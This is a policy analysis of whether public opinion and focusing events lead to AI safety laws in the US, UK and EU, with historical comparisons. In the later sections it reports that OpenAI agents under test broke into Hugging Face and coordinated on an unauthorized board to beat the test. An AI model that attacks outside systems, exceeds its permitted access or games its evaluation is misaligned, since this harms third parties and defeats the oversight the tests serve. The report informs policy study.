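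In December, Hochul signed the RAISE Act on condition that the legislature rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewrite removed the ban on dangerous releases and cut the largest fine for a first violation to $1 million. Public pressure probably helped persuade her to sign, but it mostly failed to keep the bill from being weakened. Two other explanations for her signing are plausible. She may have wanted to avoid a patchwork of state laws by matching California's, and Trump's order had just given a Democratic governor a reason to show that states could still legislate.

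Illinois is harder to judge. Its SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The governor signed it in July 2026, the month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Illinois legislature normally finishes its regular session in May, so it probably passed the audit requirement before the break-in.

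Legislators may have copied California's law and restored the audit requirement that California had dropped. States often borrow from one another this way, and it takes only a few interested legislators. Public pressure may have contributed, but audits are a technical demand, and there is little evidence that voters asked for them specifically.

### What majorities want and what the laws require

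Large majorities of Americans support independent safety standards even if these slow AI down. There is less evidence that the public supports a guaranteed off switch, but participants in Engagious' focus groups supported one, along with government testing and incident reports. The table compares these demands with the three state laws. The details of New York's law, and some of California's, come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

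| What the public wants | Closest requirement in the three state laws | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | Large developers must publish safety frameworks (California since January 2026, New York and Illinois from January 2027) | A minimum standard set by the state |
| Outside testing | Annual independent audits in Illinois from 2028 | A test that a model must pass before release |
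| A guaranteed off switch | None | The shutdown ability that SB 1047 would have required |
| Prompt incident reports | Within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | Full public access to the reports |

The laws mostly require companies to explain what they are doing, rather than to meet an outside standard. An audit can find that a company followed its own framework even if the framework was too weak. A published framework is still useful, because a state can punish a company for breaking its own rules and anyone can compare the framework with those of other companies.

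If the public wants less AI regulation once some has passed, these laws could reduce demand for testing and off switches without providing either. Britain has not yet enacted a frontier AI law, so there is no law there to compare with public demand.

### President Trump's changes of tone

In the fall of 2026 Trump changed how he talked about AI risk several times in about two months. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Later that month he told the United Nations that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. On October 4 he announced a task force on the subject, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence.

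In early November, around the midterms, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but said "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

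The unpopularity of Trump's position on AI before an election would explain why he softened his language. The summer's incidents would also explain it, because they gave security officials their own reasons to press for a task force. If the election was the main cause, the softening should have faded afterward, and by November 19 it partly had. But Trump had attached his condition about China from the start, so he may have changed his emphasis more than his position. Public pressure may have contributed to what he said, but it produced no binding rule.

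Members of Congress have proposed much stricter federal laws. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in July that a bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act had just been introduced. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal AI department, according to ABC News. Some politicians now see a reason to propose drastic measures, but these bills don't show that a majority in Congress would vote for them.

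### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

British campaigners have relied on meetings more than votes. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started in the fall of 2024. Its staff met members one at a time and asked each to sign a short statement, which García Martínez quotes in full. The statement cites warnings of extinction, says superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and calls for Britain to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI. Parliamentary staff and some members had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

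They were wrong, although the request was easier than it looks. The governing Labour Party had made that promise in its 2024 election manifesto, so Labour members who signed were asking the government to keep it. García Martínez also says that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing colleagues, and progress sped up.

All the campaign's main figures are self-reported. By early 2026, ControlAI had counted more than 110 supporting lawmakers, which rose to 125 by May. It had also counted more than 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers from over 30,000 people. That is about five messages per person, so the message total greatly overstates how many people wrote.

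British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, according to lgonza and a co-author, who belong to a group that works with ControlAI. The two credited the emails with only about five to ten of the 125 signatures. Briefings were far more effective, winning over about half of those who attended.

Emails may also have helped indirectly, by persuading a member to accept a meeting or by making the issue seem less odd. García Martínez says they made it more salient. But most of this was lobbying by a small staff, not pressure from voters. It supports the case for talking to lawmakers early, but it is weak evidence that an educated public will make them act.

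### How the campaign compares with eight others

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judged it among the fastest and most efficient. This is not an independent assessment. ControlAI staff founded and belong to the authors' group, Torchbearer Community, ControlAI could comment on the draft, and much of the data came from ControlAI. The authors disclose all this and invite criticism.

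They count 125 signatures in the 16 months from December 2024, or about 94 a year. But García Martínez says ControlAI began briefing members and asking for signatures in September 2024, which would make the rate about 75 a year.

The total also includes 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, who cannot vote on a bill in Westminster. Without them, the rate falls to about 56 a year. Zero Hour, a climate campaign that the paper treats as the closest comparison, signed up an average of about 45 members of the two Westminster houses a year. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 members of the House of Commons in its first year.

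ControlAI still did well for a team of about three parliamentary advisers working on an unfamiliar subject. Climate change and Europe were already familiar subjects when those other campaigns began. Support can also disappear quickly. The 2024 election cut the Conservative Environment Network's caucus from more than 130 members to 49.

The more important comparison is with Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, the campaign that led to Britain's Climate Change Act in 2008. About 200,000 people wrote to their representatives, and 412 members of the Commons signed a motion supporting the proposed law. ControlAI has 93 supporters in Parliament, split almost evenly between the two houses, so about 46 are in the Commons, or 7% of its members. Signing a motion commits a member to little, but a bill needs a majority to pass, and the Big Ask had mass public pressure as well as signatures.

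The companies on the other side mostly talked to ministers. Official records from late 2024 through 2025 show at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the department in charge of technology, industry representatives outnumbered others by almost nine to one. Ministers have good reasons to meet an industry, so this does not prove improper influence. But ministers largely decide what becomes law, and 125 signatures from people outside the government could not change that by themselves.

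### Emergency powers that never reached a vote

ControlAI's supporters secured two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. In the first, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), Lord Fairfax warned that the government might have only about five years to protect people from superintelligence.

In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the group worked with him on it. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) prints the amendment, new clause 12, in full. The clause would have let ministers give themselves the power to shut down data centers or the AI systems running in them. They could have used that power only if AI had helped compromise an important network and this threatened severe, large-scale harm.

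The text would have required data centers to have equipment for an emergency shutdown and to test it in regular exercises. To guard against abuse, ministers would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of an order, and operators could have appealed to the High Court against enforcement measures. This comes closer to a guaranteed off switch than any of the American laws, but Britain cannot shut down data centers in other countries.

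The Commons debated the bill on June 16 and rejected three other amendments in votes. It did not vote on new clause 12, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The most likely reason is that the clause had almost no chance of passing, since it came from 11 members and the government had comfortable majorities on the amendments that did reach a vote. Public pressure seems to have had little effect on this result.

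A cyberattack had more effect on the same bill. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) reports that in November, after an attack on Britain's welfare department that appeared to involve AI, the government promised its own amendment. This modest measure commits ministers to review whether the bill's rules should cover government services.

### Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence

On September 8, 2026, Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. Unlike the American laws, which forbid nothing, it includes a ban. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the ban would cover AI systems capable of seriously damaging national security by displacing or subverting human authorities. The bill would also restrict the steps leading to such systems, create criminal offenses that could carry prison sentences, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

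Three days later, more than 70 members of the two houses signed a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to pursue an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Fewer people signed the letter than the 125 who signed ControlAI's statement, as one would expect for a harder request. However, the letter had just begun to circulate publicly, and the two lists may not contain the same people.

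The government refused to back the bill. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government was still exploring narrower measures on national security. Bills introduced by individual members rarely pass without government help, because the government controls most of the debating time. By early December, the campaign had put a ban before Parliament, but it was not close to becoming law.

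Supporters continued to press the issue. The Welsh MP Ben Lake planned to use a Commons debate on October 26 to call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*). ControlAI intends to build this kind of gradual pressure, but its effect on government policy is hard to see so far.

### Burnham's preference for an international agreement

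On November 30, Burnham told senior members of the Commons that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point and that humans must always keep control of it. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

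According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), he wants international principles before a British AI law, and the government has given no timetable for the law. He hopes for a deal at the G20 summit in November 2027 but accepts that governments may have to start on safeguards sooner.

This was a large change in emphasis from December 2025, when the minister Kanishka Narayan said only, in a written answer, that the possibility of superintelligence must be taken seriously. Domestic law hardly changed, though. In September 2026, Lord Wood, answering for the Foreign Office, still said existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point where people use it. Two weeks before Burnham spoke, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier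 AI. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of a power to halt deployment.

Burnham did part of what the September letter asked. He declined to support the ban but promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. However, AI was already a priority for him before the letter. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads ControlAI's campaign there, had praised the new prime minister for this in July. The longer campaign might have contributed. ControlAI says it had briefed the prime minister's office by May, but that was probably before Burnham took over.

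Burnham gave a different explanation. In a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he credited conversations with AI companies and other leaders, and advice from Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute had written to him the day before that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that control might not keep up. Burnham also said officials had received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

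His account is not conclusive, because politicians like to credit experts, but it fits the sequence of events better than public pressure does. Campaigners may have contributed by making the subject more respectable before he took it up, but there is little evidence that he acted because voters demanded it.

### Records that would settle the doubtful cases

Only the paperwork on a particular law can show why someone signed it. Some of this paperwork is already public.

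- **The Senate freeze.** Senate offices log calls and letters by subject. Their daily totals for June 2025, together with the party leaders' private vote counts, would show whether senators moved after hearing from voters or after hearing from governors.
- **California and New York.** Legislative analyses in California list the groups for and against a bill. New York keeps a "bill jacket" of the letters and memos that reached the governor. Comparing successive drafts of the RAISE Act with those letters would show whose requests Hochul accepted.
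- **Illinois.** Members of the public can file "witness slips" for or against a bill before a committee hearing. Thousands of slips from individuals would suggest real public involvement, while a few dozen from organizations would not. Emails between legislators and lobbyists would show who first asked for audits.
- **Trump's changes of tone.** The task force's planning papers would show whether security officials proposed it before the fall campaign, and internal polling would show whether advisers thought his earlier position was costing votes.
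- **Burnham's turn.** The advice he received before his United Nations speech in September matters more than the institute's November letter, because he had already promised by then to put AI first at the G20. Officials can withhold advice on policy that is still taking shape, so researchers may have to start with members of Parliament, who could say how many constituents wrote to them about AI and whether they passed the letters on to ministers.

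## Whether rules can come before a disaster

Laws on dangerous technology usually follow an accident. Legislators have more problems than they can deal with, and a sudden, visible harm makes one problem a priority for a while. Political scientists call such a harm a focusing event. In *After Disaster*, Birkland examined the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that some of these events changed policy far more than others.

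Attention alone does not produce a law. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), published by the Washington think tank Brookings, explains the political scientist John Kingdon's three "streams", which mostly develop separately. In the problem stream, officials come to see something as their problem to solve. In the policy stream, experts work out proposals that could be put into practice quickly. The politics stream consists of elections, pressure from interest groups and changes in the public mood. When the three come together, a "policy window" opens, and someone with a finished proposal can get it adopted. The window closes when attention moves on, so a proposal that still needs two years of work will usually miss it.

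The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 fits this account well. According to Birkland, Congress had argued about oil spill legislation for 14 years before public outrage over the damage in Alaska ended the deadlock. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had less concrete results. Its effects were hard to see, and people had already taken sides on nuclear power.

Interest groups also compete over what an event means. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) describes how groups often try to expand or contain an issue after an accident. An oil company may call a spill one captain's mistake, while an environmental group calls it proof that tankers are unsafe. The encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* adds that an event can reveal possible future harms as well as present ones, so a small accident could lead to a law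 meant to prevent a much larger one.

In Kingdon's model, an election or a change in the public mood can also open a policy window. Public education might therefore produce a law without an accident, or it might only prepare people to demand a law after one. Four American campaigns from the last century give some idea of which is more likely.

### The drug law of 1938

In the fall of 1937, a Tennessee company sold sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poisonous solvent. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The company had not tested the solvent's safety, and no law required it to. Inspectors could seize the bottles only because the label called the drug an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not.

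The public had heard warnings for years. The 1933 bestseller *100,000,000 Guinea Pigs* accused manufacturers of experimenting on their customers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) displayed harmful products in an exhibit that reporters called the "Chamber of Horrors", and women's organizations campaigned for a new law. A bill had been before Congress since 1933, but manufacturers had helped delay it.

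President Roosevelt signed the law in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths. By then, Congress had added a requirement that companies show the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. Education had helped ensure that a bill was ready, but it had not been enough to get the bill passed.

The law was passed in response to poisonous medicines, but it was already in place when the next disaster came. In 1960 and 1961, it allowed Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, to hold back approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad.

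### Gene research in Cambridge

Cambridge, Massachusetts, wrote rules for research that combined genes from different organisms before the research had hurt anyone. Scientists worried about the risks had paused some of their own experiments in 1974 and met the next year to discuss safety. When Harvard planned a laboratory for this research in 1976, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings at which scientists disagreed, and the city council obtained a pause in the riskier work.

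The city then appointed a board of eight residents, including a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating oil business. They questioned scientists on both sides for several months. In January 1977, they recommended allowing the research under rules somewhat stricter than the federal government's, and the council made those rules law in February.

The Cambridge rules are probably the best example of an informed public making proactive policy, though that informed public consisted mainly of eight people. Residents were reacting to a building near their homes, as opponents of data centers were in 2026, but the Cambridge rules covered what people did inside the building, which most of the 2026 measures did not. Harvard was also not going to move away to avoid the rules, an advantage that few governments have with AI.

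The epidemic that some residents feared never came, probably because the danger was smaller than people had thought, though the rules may have prevented it. Federal officials relaxed their own guidelines as evidence of safety accumulated. The precaution did Cambridge little harm, and biotechnology companies later settled there in large numbers.

### Spray cans before the ozone hole

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Nobody had yet observed this loss, so their warning rested on laboratory chemistry and a calculation.

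Many Americans acted on it anyway by buying pump sprays and roll-on deodorants, and environmental groups petitioned for a ban. In 1975, Oregon passed a law against CFC sprays, and the manufacturer Johnson Wax stopped using the gases. Federal agencies banned nearly all CFC sprays in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica.

Public concern had more effect here than in the other three cases, but the conditions were unusually favorable. A shopper could act alone, the substitutes were often cheaper, and companies that sold deodorant did not need CFCs to stay in business. Most frontier AI companies have no such substitute for their main product.

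The ban also did not cover refrigerators, foam or solvents, and growth in those uses offset much of the reduction. The international treaty that PauseAI cites as a precedent came in 1987, after the discovery of the ozone hole. It was still partly proactive, because negotiations had begun before the discovery and scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole. But the public's early success was limited to a consumer product in one country, and visible damage helped bring about the global agreement.

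### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze movement wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982. That fall, voters approved freeze measures in nine of the ten states that held a vote. The House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected the idea. President Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states the following year.

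Historians disagree about what the movement achieved. In 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles, which went further than a freeze on those weapons would have. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of antinuclear movements, gives the protesters considerable credit for pushing Reagan toward negotiation. Others credit Reagan's own hatred of nuclear weapons, the American military buildup or Gorbachev's reforms.

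Reagan adopted a more conciliatory tone in January 1984, at the start of an election year and over a year before Gorbachev took power. This timing supports Wittner's view, although Reagan had other reasons to worry, including a tense confrontation with the Soviet Union the previous fall. The movement probably contributed to the change, but a treaty also needed a willing Soviet leader, which American voters could not provide.

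The freeze is a discouraging precedent for anyone who hopes to turn ballot victories into national law. Most people understood the danger, and the freeze's supporters won almost everywhere that people voted on it directly, but they still did not get the policy.

### Europe's early law and its delays

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Officials and expert advisers wrote it with little pressure from the public. In June 2023, most respondents to the German survey had still never heard of it. The Act therefore shows that a government can legislate early without a mass movement or a famous accident, although some of the harms it addressed, such as discrimination by automated systems, had already occurred.

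The 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act classified AI systems mainly by their use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers had begun to discuss such models before ChatGPT, but its popularity made the gap hard to ignore. The final law, which took effect in August 2024, requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Those rules have applied since August 2025, with the Commission's enforcement powers planned to start a year later.

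The amending regulation of July 2026 delayed other parts of the law. Most rules for high-risk uses moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and companies have until August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. Technical standards were not ready, and many companies had complained about the cost and complexity of complying. The regulation also weakened the duty to train staff.

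Companies will therefore have had more than six years between the proposal and the main rules on high-risk uses. Low public attention let experts write the law calmly, but it also made the law easier to postpone, because few voters knew about the deadline. Although the law was written early, an accident could still happen before those rules apply.

### Sorting four laws

The table applies the definitions of proactive and reactive policy to four AI laws. It splits the European rules on general-purpose models in two because they target different harms.

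| Rules | Harm they target | Had it occurred on that scale? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A catastrophe with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No | Proactive |
| EU duties for the most powerful general-purpose models | Large-scale harm, including loss of control | No | Proactive |
| EU copyright duties for general-purpose models | Training on protected work against its owners' wishes | Yes, according to many authors and artists | Reactive |
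| California's companion chatbot law, SB 243 | Suicide and other harm to users, especially children | Yes, in individual cases | Reactive |
| US Take It Down Act | Publication of sexual images without consent, including AI fakes | Yes, widely | Reactive |

The chatbot law is the hardest to classify as proactive or reactive. Governor Newsom signed it in October 2025, after several families had blamed chatbots for the deaths of their children. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. "Reactive" seems the better description, because each death is a full instance of the harm the law is meant to prevent. A supporter could still call it proactive, because a few deaths are far fewer than might follow if millions of teenagers came to rely on chatbots. The answer might be different if the law had limited how many teenagers could become dependent on chatbots.

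European lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models partly in response to ChatGPT, which was a new product rather than a harm. A government is still acting early if it writes safety rules after seeing what a technology can do but before the technology causes serious damage.

The Take It Down Act was easier to argue for because the harm had already happened. Teenagers had found fake nude images of themselves circulating at school, and one of them, Elliston Berry of Texas, campaigned for the law, which President Trump signed in May 2025. Parents of teenagers who had died played a similar part in the debate over chatbots. SB 53 had no victims of an AI catastrophe to testify for it, so its supporters had to rely mostly on experts and predictions.

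Whether a law is reactive or proactive depends on how someone describes the harm. If Congress now required companies to isolate AI systems during testing, the law would be reactive if the harm is described as break-ins by AI agents, but proactive if it is described as a break-in that shuts down a hospital. The best description to use is the one in the law itself, since sponsors and critics can each choose one that suits them.

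### The break-in at Hugging Face

The strongest recent candidate for a focusing event in AI is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. According to Fortune (2026), the attack ran from July 9 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. At first, people outside OpenAI thought one or two agents were responsible. An independent review by METR, a research institute that evaluates AI, later found that about 700 agents had attacked the site directly (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). About 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, mainly to work out how to beat the test.

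The attack was sudden and alarming, but it left computer logs rather than visible victims, such as the dying birds photographed after an oil spill. In that respect it was more like Three Mile Island than the *Exxon Valdez*.

Polls show little sign of a general change in opinion. In Quinnipiac University's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives barely changed between March and September. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, so if September's was similar, the two polls could have missed a rise of two or three points, but not a large one. The big increase came before March, so the break-in could not have caused it.

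Opinion about the pace of AI was steady too. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a January Fox News poll in which 59% of people thought AI was moving too fast. YouGov found 63% in late July, within two weeks of the disclosure, almost the same as Pew had found in February and AP-NORC found in September. The pollsters worded the question differently, but a large rise in alarm would probably have shown up.

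*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a YouGov report on a poll from September 18 to 21, is some evidence that worry grew later on. But heads of AI companies were by then calling for a slowdown, as Ortutay and Sanders reported, and their calls may have alarmed people more than the break-in did. *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, also from YouGov, links a similar rise in Britain to a week of public warnings. The break-in could still have had an indirect effect if it was one of the executives' reasons for speaking out.

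Some of the September worry about AI soon passed, whatever its cause. The share of Americans with an unfavorable view of AI fell from 51% in September to 45% in early October, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026).

Liberals and conservatives have also moved apart on AI risk. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The comparison covers three years, so it can't isolate the effect of what happened in July. But a danger that alarmed everyone should have raised concern among conservatives too, and Birkland's account of Three Mile Island suggests that an event leads to less change once people have taken sides.

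The break-in may have made AI a higher priority for voters without making them more negative about it. Just before the break-in, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). Repeating the same poll could show whether that 6% had grown. Navigator's figures show that the share of people who made AI a priority rose between December 2025 and September 2026, but not whether it rose before or after July.

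The public reaction was weak partly because many people missed the story. Most participants in the August focus groups run by Engagious had not heard about it. The story persuaded them once they heard it, and some compared it to *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Telling people about it is a task for public education, and an easier one than explaining a danger with no example.

### What companies and officials did

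People who follow AI closely reacted much faster. By July 24, executives at other AI companies were demanding that OpenAI release more details (Forlini, 2026). METR published its review in late August and called for independent investigations of serious incidents. According to The Decoder, these would cover questions such as what safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training had encouraged the behavior. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

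METR's proposal treats the break-in as one example of a wider problem. Thallam, who blamed badly built test environments, describes a narrower failure that ordinary security could prevent. Birkland would expect this kind of dispute after an accident, and its outcome will affect whether lawmakers regulate how companies train AI or only how they secure their tests.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The lawsuit shows that existing law may be of some use after a new kind of harm, as Thierer argues, but a court can judge OpenAI's precautions only after they have failed.

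The AI Kill Switch Act appeared in Congress about a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or restrict an AI system that had escaped control. A Russian news report, APN's *Что думают американцы о лидерстве в ИИ-гонке* (2026), lists the grounds for such an order as at least ten deaths, more than $100 million in economic damage, or an attempt by a model to hide its shutdown mechanisms. The attack killed nobody and probably cost far less than $100 million, so it would have qualified only if an agent had tried to hide its shutdown mechanisms.

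The bill's sponsors had probably started drafting before July, since a bipartisan bill usually takes longer than a week to prepare. If so, they had a proposal ready when the issue drew attention, as Kingdon recommends. The bill's timing does not prove that the break-in prompted it.

The attack was a focusing event for AI companies, researchers and some officials, but only weakly for the public. No binding federal law had followed by early December. This is weak evidence that none will, because Congress took about eight months to act after the sulfanilamide deaths and about 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. If Congress has passed no such law by the end of 2027, it will be fair to say that the opportunity the attack created is gone.

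### Whether early rules are better

The 1978 ban on CFC sprays was a better rule because it came early. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so no later law could have removed the gas released while governments waited for proof. Regulators also had time to consult the National Academy of Sciences and let manufacturers change their products in stages. After a disaster, regulators would have been under pressure to move faster.

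The EU AI Act supports the case for waiting. Its first draft did not address general-purpose models, which soon dominated public debate, so lawmakers had to add rules for them late in the process. They then postponed other rules because the technical standards were not ready. If the Commission had started two years later, it could have designed the law around general-purpose models from the start. But it might also have faced a larger industry with more to lose, as Collingridge warned.

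Regulators in 1978 had to know that one family of gases was dangerous and that spray cans could work without it, whereas European officials had to predict how companies would use a technology that was still changing. A rule that frontier AI companies must isolate dangerous tests from the internet is closer to the CFC ban, since regulators can identify the test and the precaution now. A list of the uses that will prove most dangerous in 2030 would have the same weakness as the EU's first draft, because it would rely on prediction.
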